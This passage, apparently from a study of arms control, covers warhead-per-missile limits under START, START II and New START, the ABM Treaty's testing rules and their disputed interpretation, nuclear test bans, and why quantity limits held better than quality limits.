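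Several rules made reloading slower or easier to notice. When a country took any warheads off a Minuteman III, or more than two off any other missile, it had to destroy the platform that held them and install a new one. Missiles of the same type with different declared loads had to be kept apart, with ICBMs at different bases and submarine missiles based on different oceans. Without that separation, an inspector who found three warheads on a missile could not have known whether that missile was allowed to carry three.

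Cutting 500 Minuteman III missiles from three warheads to one would use 1,000 of the 1,250 warhead removals that START allowed on existing missiles. START therefore permitted, but did not require, the single-warhead ICBM force that the United States eventually adopted.

### START II's ban

In January 1992 President George H. W. Bush proposed eliminating all ICBMs with multiple warheads. He and President Boris Yeltsin signed START II in Moscow a year later. According to NTI's *START II Treaty*, the treaty allowed no warheads on such ICBMs from 1 January 2003 and banned producing or testing the missiles after that date. It also required Russia to destroy every SS-18. Submarine missiles could keep several warheads, up to a total of 1,750 for each side.

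Bush's letter to the Senate, reproduced in FAS's *START II Article-by-Article Analysis* (1993), called land-based missiles with multiple warheads "the most destabilizing type of nuclear weapons system". The exchange calculation supports him, since an attacker that fires two warheads at each silo uses up more than twice as many warheads as it destroys when each missile carries only one.

The terms for existing silos and missiles tried to balance cost against the risk that a country would reverse the change:

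- Russia could keep 90 SS-18 silos for single-warhead missiles of the SS-25 type. It had to pour concrete five metres deep at the bottom and fit a ring near the top that was too narrow for an SS-18. It had to destroy the remaining 64 that START left it.
- Russia could also keep 105 of its 170 SS-19s by reducing each from six warheads to one, in the silos where they already stood.
- The United States had to remove the MX from its silos or destroy them, but it could keep every Minuteman III with one warhead.
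- Either side could take up to four warheads off its submarine missiles. The State Department expected to keep 18 Trident submarines and cut each missile from eight warheads to four.

START II also dropped START's requirement to destroy the old platforms, which made the American reductions especially easy to reverse. The United States could have put 1,728 warheads back on 18 submarines with 24 missiles each, and 1,000 back on 500 Minuteman IIIs. Russia could have put 525 back on its SS-19s, but the treaty required it to destroy its SS-18s and give up its SS-24s.

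### Why START II never took effect

The imbalance was one of the main Russian objections. According to NTI's *START II*, a 1998 report by the research staff of the Duma, Russia's lower house of parliament, repeated the opponents' complaint that the Americans had secured terms for "reducing without destroying".

Russia's finances were as large an obstacle. Boese (2002), in *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*, explained that Russia kept a greater share of its warheads on ICBMs with MIRVs than the United States did. After destroying those missiles, it would have had to build many expensive single-warhead missiles to match the Americans. To ease this concern, Bill Clinton and Yeltsin agreed in 1997 to extend the deadline to the end of 2007 and to seek a further treaty with a ceiling of 2,000 to 2,500 warheads, which would have spared Russia from building several hundred new missiles.

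By then ratification was tied up with other disputes. The US Senate had approved the original text in January 1996, but not the 1997 extension. The Duma linked its vote to American air strikes on Iraq, among other things, and did not approve START II until April 2000, by 288 votes to 131. Under the Russian ratification law, the treaty could enter into force only if the Senate approved the extension and several 1997 agreements about missile defence. According to the US Congressional Research Service (CRS 2003), the Clinton administration never submitted the missile-defence agreements.

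The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on 13 June 2002, and the next day Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II. Russia's Foreign Ministry blamed the withdrawal and the American failure to ratify START II and the 1997 agreements (Acronym Institute, *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty/Russia Withdrawal from START II, June 13/14*, 2002). Boese judged the announcement more symbolic than substantive. Three weeks earlier the two presidents had signed a treaty that limited total warheads and did not mention MIRVs. A State Department spokesman said that President George W. Bush was "not terribly concerned" about how Russia deployed its warheads.

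The United States retired its MX missiles by 2005 anyway. Russia kept SS-18s and SS-19s in service and developed another ICBM with several warheads. START still prevented Russia from simply adding warheads to its newest missile, the single-warhead Topol-M. Boese noted that Russia would have to modify the missile and declare a new type. Russia did so with the Yars, which entered service after START expired in December 2009 and which reference works commonly list with up to four warheads.

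### New START and the single-warhead Minuteman

New START, in force from February 2011, had no cap on warheads per missile. It gave each party the right to decide the "composition and structure" of its own forces (Atomwaffen A-Z, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*). It counted the re-entry vehicles actually on deployed missiles instead of attributing a set number to each missile type. It also capped launchers and bombers at 800, whether deployed or not, according to an extract in Aspenia Online (2010).

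Bombers were the exception, since each counted as one warhead no matter how many it could carry. Eric Edelman, a former Pentagon official, noted in a 2021 paper for CSBA, an American research centre, that this let both countries hold more than 1,550 warheads. The count for missiles was close to exact. Inspectors could choose a missile at a base and count the objects on its front end, though the host could keep those objects under covers.

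New START counted the warheads actually on each missile, so it did not need START's rules on downloading. A missile carrying one warhead counted as one warhead, and its owner could leave the other places empty without replacing the platform that held the warheads. But neither government could be sure how quickly the other might fill the empty places.

The United States used this freedom to finish the change planned under START II. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that crews at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana removed the last extra warhead from a Minuteman III on 16 June 2014.

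The same magazine has since written, wrongly, that New START limited ICBMs to one warhead. The treaty's limit on total warheads only made a larger load unattractive. Putting three warheads on each of 400 Minuteman IIIs would have used 1,200 of the 1,550 warheads allowed to the United States, leaving 350 for its submarines and bombers. American planners preferred to put most of their warheads at sea, where an attacker could not easily find them.

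Russia instead put more warheads on each launcher, because it had fewer launchers and needed to stay level with the United States. When the two sides last exchanged figures, in September 2022, Russia had 1,549 warheads on 540 deployed missiles and bombers, and the United States had 1,420 on 659.

### Loading since February 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, described a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they discussed a new agreement. Even if both sides kept to it, it would have ended in August.

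In February, a spokesman for Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the ICBM force, told The War Zone that the command was ready to put more warheads on the Minuteman III (*USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*). The Russian news agency Interfax added in *Командование глобального удара США готово при необходимости усилить ядерный потенциал* that this would happen only on the president's orders and that the government had not presented any concrete plan to enlarge the arsenal. Returning all 400 missiles to three warheads each would add 800 warheads.

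On 3 March the Air Force launched an unarmed Minuteman III with two test re-entry vehicles, according to Air Force Global Strike Command's *GT 255* (2026). It had already flown the missile with three in 2023 and in November 2024, while New START was in force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Test Launches Unarmed ICBM with Two Reentry Vehicles*. New START counted the warheads on missiles in silos, not the re-entry vehicles flown in tests, so the Air Force could keep its crews and equipment ready to put more warheads back on its missiles.

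The Navy moved sooner, and had begun putting more missiles on some submarines within a week of the expiry, according to Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026). (The article calls them ICBMs, but submarines carry SLBMs.) The Navy had disabled four of the 24 launch tubes on each submarine to meet the treaty's limits. The War Zone's *Number Of Nuclear Warheads New Sentinel ICBMs Will Carry Now An Open Question* reports that it is undecided whether the Sentinel, the Minuteman's planned replacement, will carry one warhead or several.

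Russia kept multiple warheads on some of its ICBMs, so it can add more without reintroducing the practice. How many it can add depends on how many warhead positions it left empty on its missiles to stay under New START's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. American inspectors have not been able to check this since March 2020, when the pandemic halted visits. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023.

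### Why the count held

Warheads are counted in whole numbers, so the caps avoided the disputes over estimates and margins that throw-weight had caused. If an SS-18 had been tested with an eleventh warhead, radars could have tracked the extra object as it fell towards the test range. Decoys might have made the warheads harder to count, but the rule on release manoeuvres meant that analysts could count those manoeuvres as well.

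The ability to deliver more warheads was also harder to hide than an improvement in accuracy. Before a country could rely on a bus that delivered fourteen warheads, its engineers had to test it, and the test would show the other side the fourteen manoeuvres.

The caps were also fairly easy to accept, because they mostly matched numbers both sides had already reached. They forced some restraint, such as limiting the MX to ten warheads instead of a possible twelve. The much more demanding ban in START II failed before anyone could test how well it held. The record of its failure contains complaints about cost, fairness and missile defence, but very little doubt that inspectors could tell one warhead from several.

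Flight tests showed how many warheads a missile could carry, but were weaker evidence of how many it did carry. Under SALT II, the Soviet Union had to trust that Minuteman IIIs, which had been tested with seven warheads, carried only three when deployed. START's inspections largely solved that problem. None of the treaties solved the problem of spare warheads in storage. The Minuteman III can still return to three warheads because the United States kept the extra warheads and continued to flight-test the missile with more than one.

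## Limits on testing and development: the ABM Treaty and nuclear test limits

Caps on warheads applied to missiles that engineers had already designed and flown, but a rule can also apply earlier, to the tests that turn an idea into a working weapon. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted such tests for some kinds of missile defence, and a series of agreements between 1963 and 1996 restricted them for nuclear explosives.

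Nixon and Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty together with the SALT I agreement on offensive missiles. Both governments expected that if one side built a nationwide defence, the other would build more missiles to get through it. The treaty banned nationwide defences and allowed each side two local ones, with up to 100 interceptor missiles at each. A 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one site per side.

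### Article V and Agreed Statement D

In Article V, each party promised not to "develop, test, or deploy" anti-missile systems or components based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Mobile equipment would have made the limit on sites meaningless, since a truck-mounted system could defend Moscow one month and Leningrad the next, and a satellite passes over the whole country. A government could also have built such equipment secretly in factories and deployed it before its rival could respond. The ban on development and testing was meant to keep both countries several years away from a working system.

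The negotiators also had to deal with weapons that did not yet exist, such as lasers that could destroy a warhead in flight. Agreed Statement D, which they attached to the treaty, covers future ABM systems "based on other physical principles" that could replace interceptors, launchers or radars (Federation of American Scientists, *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements*, 1972). If anyone created one, the two sides would have to discuss and agree on specific limits before either could deploy it.

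Together, the two provisions treated the same technology differently depending on where it was based. A laser on a satellite or a truck could not be developed, tested or deployed, while one fixed to the ground at an agreed test range could be developed and tested but not deployed. Nixon had ordered this split in August 1971 because the United States wanted to continue a secret programme on ground-based lasers. The agreed test ranges were White Sands in New Mexico, Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific and Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan. Each country could have no more than 15 ABM launchers at its ranges, according to NTI.

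### Where development began

The treaty does not define "develop". Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate in 1972 that the ban started when a prototype or "breadboard model" (a rough working version of a device) left the laboratory for field testing, because satellites and other national technical means could not check what happened indoors. Soviet negotiators accepted this reading in practice, but the two sides never wrote it down as a joint definition. *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, cited other testimony that seemed to allow development up to deployment.

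Later events supported Smith's reasoning. In the 1980s the US Defense Department warned that a laser at Sary Shagan could probably attack satellites. Americans who visited the building in July 1989 found a 20-kilowatt carbon dioxide laser, hundreds of times too weak for an anti-missile weapon. Before the visit, analysts could measure the building's electricity supply and the size of its mirror mounting, but not the power of the beam. Proposals to ban AI research face the same difficulty.

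Large radars were much easier to judge. The treaty required new radars for early warning of missile attack to stand at the edge of the country and face outwards, where they would be of little use for guiding interceptors. It also limited most other phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically, to a "potential" of three million. Potential was a stand-in measure, calculated by multiplying the mean emitted power in watts by the antenna's area in square metres. A radar with a 300-square-metre antenna would reach the limit at 10 kilowatts. In 1983 American satellites detected a huge Soviet early-warning radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The Soviet government denied a violation for years, then admitted it and agreed in 1989 to dismantle the radar.

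### The "broad" interpretation of 1985

In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme to defend the whole United States against missiles, partly with weapons in space. On 6 October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the ABM Treaty allowed developing and testing systems that used new physical concepts. Smith replied that this interpretation would make the treaty "a dead letter", according to the Los Angeles Times (1985).

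Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, had supplied the argument. Article II defines an ABM system as one that counters strategic ballistic missiles, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Sofaer treated the list as part of the definition, so he concluded that a laser-based system was not an "ABM system" and Article V did not apply to it. Only Agreed Statement D applied, and it restricted only deployment. He added that Statement D would be redundant on the traditional, "narrow" reading, because Article III already banned every deployment it did not specifically allow.

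Harbour (1989), in *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative*, compared the two readings and firmly favored the narrow one. She observed that in English a phrase set off by a comma adds information without restricting what comes before it, and that "currently" would be pointless if the list were permanent. Statement D also uses the term "ABM systems" for the future devices. On the objection about redundancy, she cited Raymond Garthoff, one of the American negotiators, who replied that no rule forbids repetition in a treaty.

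The negotiating record was Sofaer's best evidence. In the autumn of 1971 Soviet delegates still wanted to define an ABM system by its components, and they resisted limits on technology that nobody had described. But on 15 September Viktor Karpov, the Soviet negotiator handling Article V, agreed that its wording covered "any type of present or future components". Harbour attributes the later resistance to the separate question of fixed lasers and to a Soviet fear that vague wording would cover ordinary air defences. Part of the confusion was deliberate, because the American negotiators had orders not to reveal which technologies they had in mind, and both delegations were trying to learn about the other's lasers without discussing their own.

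From 1972 to 1985, official American and Soviet statements followed the narrow reading, including annual reports from the American president to Congress and a 1983 interview with a senior Soviet general. Neither country tested an anti-missile laser in space during those years, but this is weaker evidence of how they read the treaty, since neither could have built a useful one.

Supporters of the broad reading also argued that the narrow one was unfair to the United States. The CIA's *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, a copy of draft findings by the minority staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, asserted that Moscow had always considered such testing legal for itself and was now urging the narrow reading on Washington to stifle SDI. Senator Ted Stevens cited claims that the Soviet Union had fired lasers at objects in space, but by his account those lasers were at a fixed site on the ground,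 and the narrow reading also allowed fixed lasers.

The broad reading would have gained the administration less than one might expect from the dispute over it. An internal American paper published by the State Department concluded that the traditional reading was sufficient for the planned five-year, $26 billion SDI programme. Neither reading allowed testing of the weapon closest to readiness, a rocket fired from a satellite, because it was plainly an interceptor missile.

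After European allies objected, Secretary of State George Shultz announced that SDI would keep to the narrow reading, though he considered the broad reading fully justified. The Los Angeles Times' *The Reykjavik Summit* reports his assurance that the narrow reading allowed all the tests the United States then planned.

### How Congress responded

Senators had their own objection, because the Constitution requires their consent to treaties. Sofaer at first claimed that the Senate's 1972 hearings supported him. Sam Nunn, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, studied the hearings and reported that they showed "beyond a reasonable doubt" that senators had understood the treaty to ban what Reagan wanted to test (the Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Assails Administration on ABM Policy*). He accused Sofaer of omitting key testimony. By May 1987 Sofaer had conceded that some Nixon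 officials implied the narrow reading to the Senate, but he still called the broad one "fully justified" (the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty*).

From late 1987 Congress refused to fund SDI tests that went beyond the narrow reading, although the administration negotiated wording that did not mention the treaty. In May 1988 the Senate approved the INF Treaty on the condition that presidents could not, without its consent, adopt a reading that contradicted what the executive branch had told senators. The funding restriction was probably more effective, because the programme could not run tests without money. The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading in 1993.

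Congress's limit left open what counted as a test. The treaty barred governments from testing other kinds of equipment "in an ABM mode", and the American statement of 1972 took this to include firing an interceptor at a target that flew like a strategic missile. SDI planners designed Zenith Star, a space laser that never flew, to attack rockets that accelerated downwards instead of upwards, and Defense Department lawyers judged the plan legal. In 1988 Brent Scowcroft, soon to be national security adviser to George H. W. Bush, proposed asking whether the United States would object if the Soviets ran the same test.

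Soviet officials suggested replacing such judgements with lists and numbers. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Gorbachev proposed in April 1987 that experts list the devices that neither side could put into space, and earlier press reports described Soviet interest in limiting the power of lasers tested there. The American government did not take up the idea.

### Interceptor and target speeds, 1997

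Numerical limits came into the treaty because of a different problem. After Iraq fired short-range missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia in 1991, the United States increased its work on defences against such missiles. The ABM Treaty allowed these defences, but Article VI forbade giving them the ability to stop strategic missiles, and the treaty set no numerical threshold for what counted as strategic.

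On 26 September 1997 the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed two agreed statements in New York. They allowed a system whose interceptor flew at 3 kilometres per second or less, as long as its owner never tested it against a target faster than 5 kilometres per second or with a range above 3,500 kilometres. The two target limits roughly match, because a missile needs a speed of about 5.2 kilometres per second to fly 3,500 kilometres on the most efficient path. An ICBM with a range of 10,000 kilometres needs about 7.2 kilometres per second.

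Faster interceptors can defend a wider area, and the governments could not agree on a rule for them. The second statement applied the same limits to their test targets and banned space-based versions. It did not declare that a faster system within those limits was legal, and left each country to judge its own programmes. The United States wanted this freedom for a ship-based interceptor its Navy was planning.

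The target rule restricted tests in order to limit what interceptors could do. A country could measure the speed of a rival's test target by radar, but it could only guess how well the interceptor would do against something faster. The rule's weakness is that an interceptor that has hit a target moving at 5 kilometres per second may also hit some moving at 6, though its owner could not be confident of it. The statements never took effect because Clinton did not submit them to the Senate.

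### The American withdrawal

In October 2001 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld announced that, because of the treaty's limits, the Pentagon had postponed several tests, including one in which a ship's radar would have tracked a long-range target missile. According to Dawn's *The ABM Treaty*, the ban on sea, air, space and mobile land systems was the provision that George W. Bush's administration considered an obstacle. Bush gave notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001, and it took effect the following June (Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*).

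The United States first destroyed an ICBM-type target with a ship-launched missile in November 2020, 18 years after the ban on such tests ended. Cost and engineering account for much of that delay, but the ABM Treaty had also kept the Navy from starting earlier, as its negotiators intended.

### The experiment and the product

The ABM Treaty banned both the testing and the deployment of mobile missile defences, but only the deployment of fixed lasers. Nuclear test treaties, by contrast, restrict explosions but let a government build any warhead it trusts to work.

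| Rule | The experiment | The finished weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Article V, mobile and space-based ABM systems | Illegal from field testing onwards | Illegal |
| Agreed Statement D, fixed ABM systems using new principles | Legal at agreed ranges | Illegal until both sides agree limits |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | Illegal above 150 kilotons | Legal at any yield |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1996 (not in force) | All nuclear explosions illegal | Legal |

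If a treaty bans only the finished weapon, engineers can complete a design and wait for the treaty to end. A ban on testing alone stops working once someone can get the same knowledge another way.

### The 150-kiloton threshold

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 moved American, Soviet and British tests underground. In July 1974 Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. Both governments said in 1976 that they would observe it, although it did not enter into force until December 1990.

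The 150-kiloton limit did little to restrict the size of new warheads. A modern warhead has two stages, a fission bomb called the primary and a second stage that the primary compresses and ignites. Designers could fire the primary at full strength with only part of the fuel in the second stage, then calculate the full yield. The American B83 bomb went into production in 1983 with a yield of about 1.2 megatons, eight times the limit. The 475-kiloton warhead on Trident II followed a few years later.

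Checking the threshold was difficult too, because outsiders measured explosions by the shock waves that travelled through the earth. The magnitude m of the signal rises with the yield Y roughly as

m = a + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

where a depends on the rock under the test site. The ground beneath Nevada absorbs more of the signal than the ground beneath the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so the same explosion looks larger in Kazakhstan. An error of a third of a unit in a changes the estimated yield by a factor of 2.8, enough to make a legal 150-kiloton test look like one of more than 400. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations on the strength of such estimates, which many American seismologists disputed. In 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's site, and a 1990 protocol provided for measurements on site at larger tests.

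### The 1996 test ban and its status

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, bans all nuclear explosions but does not define the term. The nuclear powers had discussed allowing very small explosions before President Clinton adopted a zero-yield position in 1995. The United States interprets the ban as allowing subcritical experiments, in which chemical explosives compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction.

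By late 2025, 178 states had ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but it cannot enter into force until all 44 states it names have done so, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. A worldwide network of seismic and other stations already monitors for nuclear tests, but no one can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force.

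Most states have respected the ban anyway. The United States last tested in 1992 and China in 1996, and only North Korea has tested since 1998. On 30 October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, said a few days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

The test ban restricts weapon design least in the countries that tested most. The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests and China 45, so American designers have far more data for checking their computer models. A state that has done few tests would struggle to produce a small, reliable two-stage warhead without doing more. Even so, the United States has changed its weapons since 1992 without a nuclear test, and one of those changes greatly increased their effect.

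### The new fuze on the W76-1

A refurbishment that ran from 2008 to 2018 gave the W76 submarine warhead a new fuze, the part that controls when the warhead explodes. The refurbished warhead is called the W76-1. Its nuclear part remained a 1970s design with a yield of about 100 kilotons.

To destroy a hardened silo, a warhead has to explode inside a dome-shaped space above it. With the older fuze, a warhead on a slightly long path passed through this space and exploded beyond it. The new fuze measures the warhead's height shortly before it re-enters the atmosphere, calculates how far past the target it would land, and detonates it earlier, inside the dome. The fuze cannot correct for a warhead that falls short, so planners can aim slightly long.

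According to figures published by Hans Kristensen, Matthew McKinzie and Theodore Postol, the fuze raises the chance that one W76 warhead destroys a silo able to withstand 10,000 pounds per square inch from about 50 percent to about 86 percent. In Hafemeister's formula, that increase requires K to be 2.8 times as high, which agrees with their estimate, mentioned earlier, of a threefold gain in killing power. Without the fuze, the same increase would require a yield of about 480 kilotons, close to that of Trident II's larger warhead.

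The estimate depends on the missile's accuracy and the strength of Russian silos, both of which governments keep secret. If the silos could withstand only 2,000 pounds per square inch, the same formula would give about 87 percent for the old fuze and more than 99 percent for the new one, a much smaller change. The calculation also leaves out missile failures and does not apply to Russia's submarines and truck-mounted missiles. These objections weaken the claim that a first strike could disarm Russia more than the claim that the warhead has improved.

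A nuclear test ban could not have stopped the fuze, because developing it required no nuclear explosion. Its designers did need missile flight tests to show that it worked, and the American proposal of March 1977 would have limited flight tests of submarine missiles to six a year.

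## Why limits on numbers were easier to agree and keep than limits on quality

Most treaty limits on the number of ships, launchers and warheads held while they were in force, but limits on the quality of weapons had a more mixed record. In the table, tolerance is the margin a treaty allowed before a change became a breach.

| Limit | Kind | How rivals observed it | Tolerance | Breached? | What improved instead |
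|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle fleet tonnage, 1922–36 | Quantity | Ship lists, attachés | None | No | Speed and gun range of old ships |
| Cruiser tonnage, 1930–36 | Quantity | Declared weights | None | In effect, by Japan's false weights | Number of guns on each ship |
| Gun calibre, 1922–36 | Quality | Sight, photographs | None | No | Gun elevation, aiming |
| Weight of each ship, 1922–39 | Quality | Declarations, hull dimensions | None | Yes, by up to 30 percent | Engines, layout of armour |
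| Rebuilding of old battleships, 1922–36 | Quality | Photographs, attachés | 3,000 tons | In part | Speed, gun elevation |
| Missile launchers, SALT I and II | Quantity | Satellites | None | The US alleged a Soviet breach in 1985 | Warheads per missile, accuracy |
| Silo size, SALT I | Quality | Satellites | 10–15 percent | Not clearly | Size of the missile inside |
| New missile types, SALT II | Quality | Radar, test signals | 5 percent | Yes, on later Soviet figures | Accuracy, submarine missiles |
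| Warheads per missile, SALT II and START | Quality | Flight tests, later inspections | None | None proven | Accuracy |
| Mobile and space-based missile defences, 1972–2002 | Quality | Satellites, radar | None | None proven | Fixed lasers, short-range defences |
| Yield of nuclear tests, from 1974 | Quality | Seismometers | None | Disputed | Calculation of larger yields |
| Range of ground-launched missiles, INF Treaty | Quality | Flight tests, inspections until 2001 | None | Yes, by Russia, according to the US | Missiles on ships and aircraft |
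| Deployed warheads, New START | Quantity | Inspections until 2020 | None | None proven | Warhead fuzes |

Governments kept three of the nine quality limits: those on gun calibre, warheads per missile and mobile missile defences. At least one party broke, or probably broke, the limits on ship weight, new missile types and missile range. Governments partly evaded or argued over the other three. The clearest evasion of a quantity limit also depended on misreporting a quality, because the 1930 treaty limited cruisers by total tonnage and Japan understated the weight of its cruisers.

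Limits on numbers were not always easier to agree. In 1922 the naval powers agreed limits on the size and guns of cruisers but not on their total, and in 1936 they agreed limits on quality after giving up on totals. A ceiling on calibre applies equally to all countries and, unlike a ratio, does not rank them. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) treats the 10-to-6 ratio that Britain and the United States imposed on Japan as a way of seeking advantage through arms control.

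Nuclear negotiators found limits on numbers easier to settle than limits on quality. In November 1974 Ford and Brezhnev agreed on the main totals for SALT II in two days at Vladivostok, but negotiators did not settle the definition of a new missile type until shortly before the treaty was signed in 1979. By 1974 the two arsenals were roughly equal, so equal ceilings left neither side behind. Gessert and Cover had thought that arms agreements in general were likely to succeed only if the parties saw an approximate balance and wanted to prevent future imbalances more than to correct existing ones.

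### What outsiders can see

The simplest explanation is that rivals can count weapons more easily than they can judge their quality. The political scientist David Kearn argues in his book on great-power arms control that cooperation on quality depends on how much military effect states expect from a new technology and how confidently they can monitor one another. Foster (1975), in *The Future of Conventional Arms Control*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, was more pessimistic, expecting few if any cases in which governments could reliably impose and verify a limit on a particular weapon.

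His example was the laser-guided bomb, which needs a laser to light up the target, a sensor to find the laser spot and fins to steer towards it. Blocking any one of these would block the weapon. But a small team could develop all three with available technology, and outsiders might see nothing until an air force deployed the bombs in large numbers. Foster recommended limiting something that the new weapons depended on and that was easier to count, such as stocks of supplies in Europe.

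The naval record supports part of this explanation. In 1932 the British Admiralty told the cabinet that nobody needed inspectors to learn how many ships a rival had or how large their guns were, and that outsiders would easily notice if a ship was far over the weight limit. Coe and Vaynman quote these judgements in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) and accept that small tonnage violations looked marginal at the time. The Admiralty was right about numbers and guns but too confident about weight, since Italy already had overweight Zara-class cruisers in service.

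Differences in visibility distinguish some quality limits from others better than they distinguish quality limits from limits on numbers. Observers could see a gun's calibre and track each re-entry vehicle on radar, but they had to estimate a ship's weight or a missile's throw-weight. When the error in an estimate was as large as the treaty's tolerance, as it was for new missile types, even honest analysts could not settle a close case.

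Better observation also made some limits possible. Talks on a freeze of strategic missiles failed in 1964, and the SALT I talks succeeded eight years later. Coe and Vaynman credit the satellites that came into use in between. Satellites are probably only part of the reason, because President Johnson's 1964 proposal would have frozen the characteristics of the missiles as well as their number. SALT I did not limit most characteristics, so it needed less checking.

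### Definitions that go out of date

Quality limits also require negotiators to describe weapons that do not exist yet. Gessert and Cover estimated that a new generation of each major weapon appeared every ten to fifteen years, about as long as the Washington treaty lasted. Foster saw a deeper problem with non-nuclear arms because nobody had a generally accepted model for tanks and guided weapons. Nuclear analysts had one for a missile exchange and could use it to calculate how a new defence would affect the exchange.

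Precise definitions helped less than this argument implies. The Washington delegates defined standard displacement precisely, but Italy and Japan still exceeded the limits on it. Missile analysts had an agreed formula for lethality, but no treaty used it because it required data on missile accuracy, which a rival could not observe.

Quantity limits go out of date too. SALT I froze the number of launchers in 1972, two years after the United States began putting several warheads on each missile. The Soviet Union then used the SS-19 to multiply its warheads without adding launchers. An outdated limit like this is easy to keep because it no longer stops a government from doing what it most wants to do, which is part of the reason quantity limits have a good record.

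### Effort that moves to whatever is unlimited

Competition moved elsewhere under both kinds of limit, as the last column of the table shows in every row. Foster expected the same of a cap on military budgets, warning that it could start a race in quality as each government tried to get more from a fixed sum.

This displacement helps to explain why governments preferred quantity limits, though not why quality limits failed more often. A cap on numbers let weapons laboratories keep working, which helped to win votes for SALT. A cap on quality pushes states to build more weapons, which is expensive. Britain accepted that in 1936 because it could afford the number of ships it wanted only if they were small.

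Gessert and Cover also thought that competition in numbers was more dangerous than competition in quality, at least between the superpowers' non-nuclear forces. Each new weapon upset part of the balance and forced an expensive response, but because both sides kept responding, no single improvement changed the overall balance much. They added that some improvements were worth having, such as precision guidance, which could cut the number of bombs needed to destroy a target by a factor of ten or more and so spare people living nearby. They concluded that the most distinctive benefit of a quality limit was saving money, which is a weaker motive than avoiding war.

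### Inspection that reveals too much

Coe and Vaynman ask why governments often refuse to open their bases and factories to inspectors, when they could always prove compliance with a treaty this way and both sides would save money. They argue that governments refuse because inspectors would also learn other things. An agreement needs enough transparency for the rival to trust it and enough secrecy for the inspected state to stay safe, and sometimes no level of inspection provides both.

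Their model shows how much transparency a treaty needs. Suppose a state can arm secretly at a cost k, with a probability λ of succeeding before the rival can react. Success would bring a gain G over what the state would have if the treaty collapsed, and would also reveal the cheating. If the effort has not yet succeeded, the rival detects it with probability τ. The most that the treaty can offer the state is S. Leaving out the discount on future gains, the state has reason to comply if

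(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain. The examples here use invented values of 10 for S, 40 for G and 1 for k. A battleship takes years to build, so if λ is 0.05, the rival needs only about a 5 percent chance of detecting the effort in each period. If the weapon is small, or a civilian factory could switch to making it, λ might be 0.2, and the rival needs a 63 percent chance. Coe and Vaynman add that a ceiling of one hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a ceiling of zero, since a few hidden weapons change the balance less. This favours quantity limits, because a ban on a new type is a ceiling of zero.

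The evidence from the 1920s and 1930s concerns armies and air forces, which the powers discussed limiting but never limited. Allied inspectors had checked German disarmament effectively after 1919, so the powers knew that inspection could work. Britain still refused to accept it at home. The Admiralty feared that inspectors would find its stocks of war material dangerously low, and ministers worried that France would then stop believing in Britain's promise to defend it. American officials feared that Japan would learn how weak the defences of the Philippines were.

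The INF Treaty shows how negotiators could reduce the conflict between inspection and military secrecy. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept Soviet visits to its most secret factories. In later talks it proposed access to a single missile plant, with a sensor that could tell whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. Soviet leaders meanwhile concluded that their generals objected to inspections more to hide incompetence than to protect military strength.

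The same reasoning suggests why inspectors could count warheads but did not measure accuracy. The host could keep warheads covered while they were counted, but checking accuracy would mean examining the guidance system or the aiming points of test flights, which are among a missile force's best-kept secrets. But secrecy does not explain every failure. The Soviet Union refused to reveal the SS-13's throw-weight in the 1980s and declared it for START a few years later, after relations had improved.

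Civilian uses make the problem worse. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) describes the dilemma of governments that want to restrain a military technology without losing its valuable civilian uses. In 1921 American officials ruled out limits on military aircraft because, unlike warships, they could not be clearly separated from the civilian industry.

### The value of a technical lead

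A government that expects to stay ahead has little reason to accept a limit on quality. Foster's *Is There a Case for Qualitative Constraints on Conventional Armaments?* (1975) asked whether such limits were in the American interest or whether new technology already favoured the United States. His longer paper set out an argument for leaving technology unrestricted. A rival's planners can calculate the effect of a familiar weapon, but a new one of uncertain performance makes them more cautious, so uncertainty may be the cheapest deterrent available.

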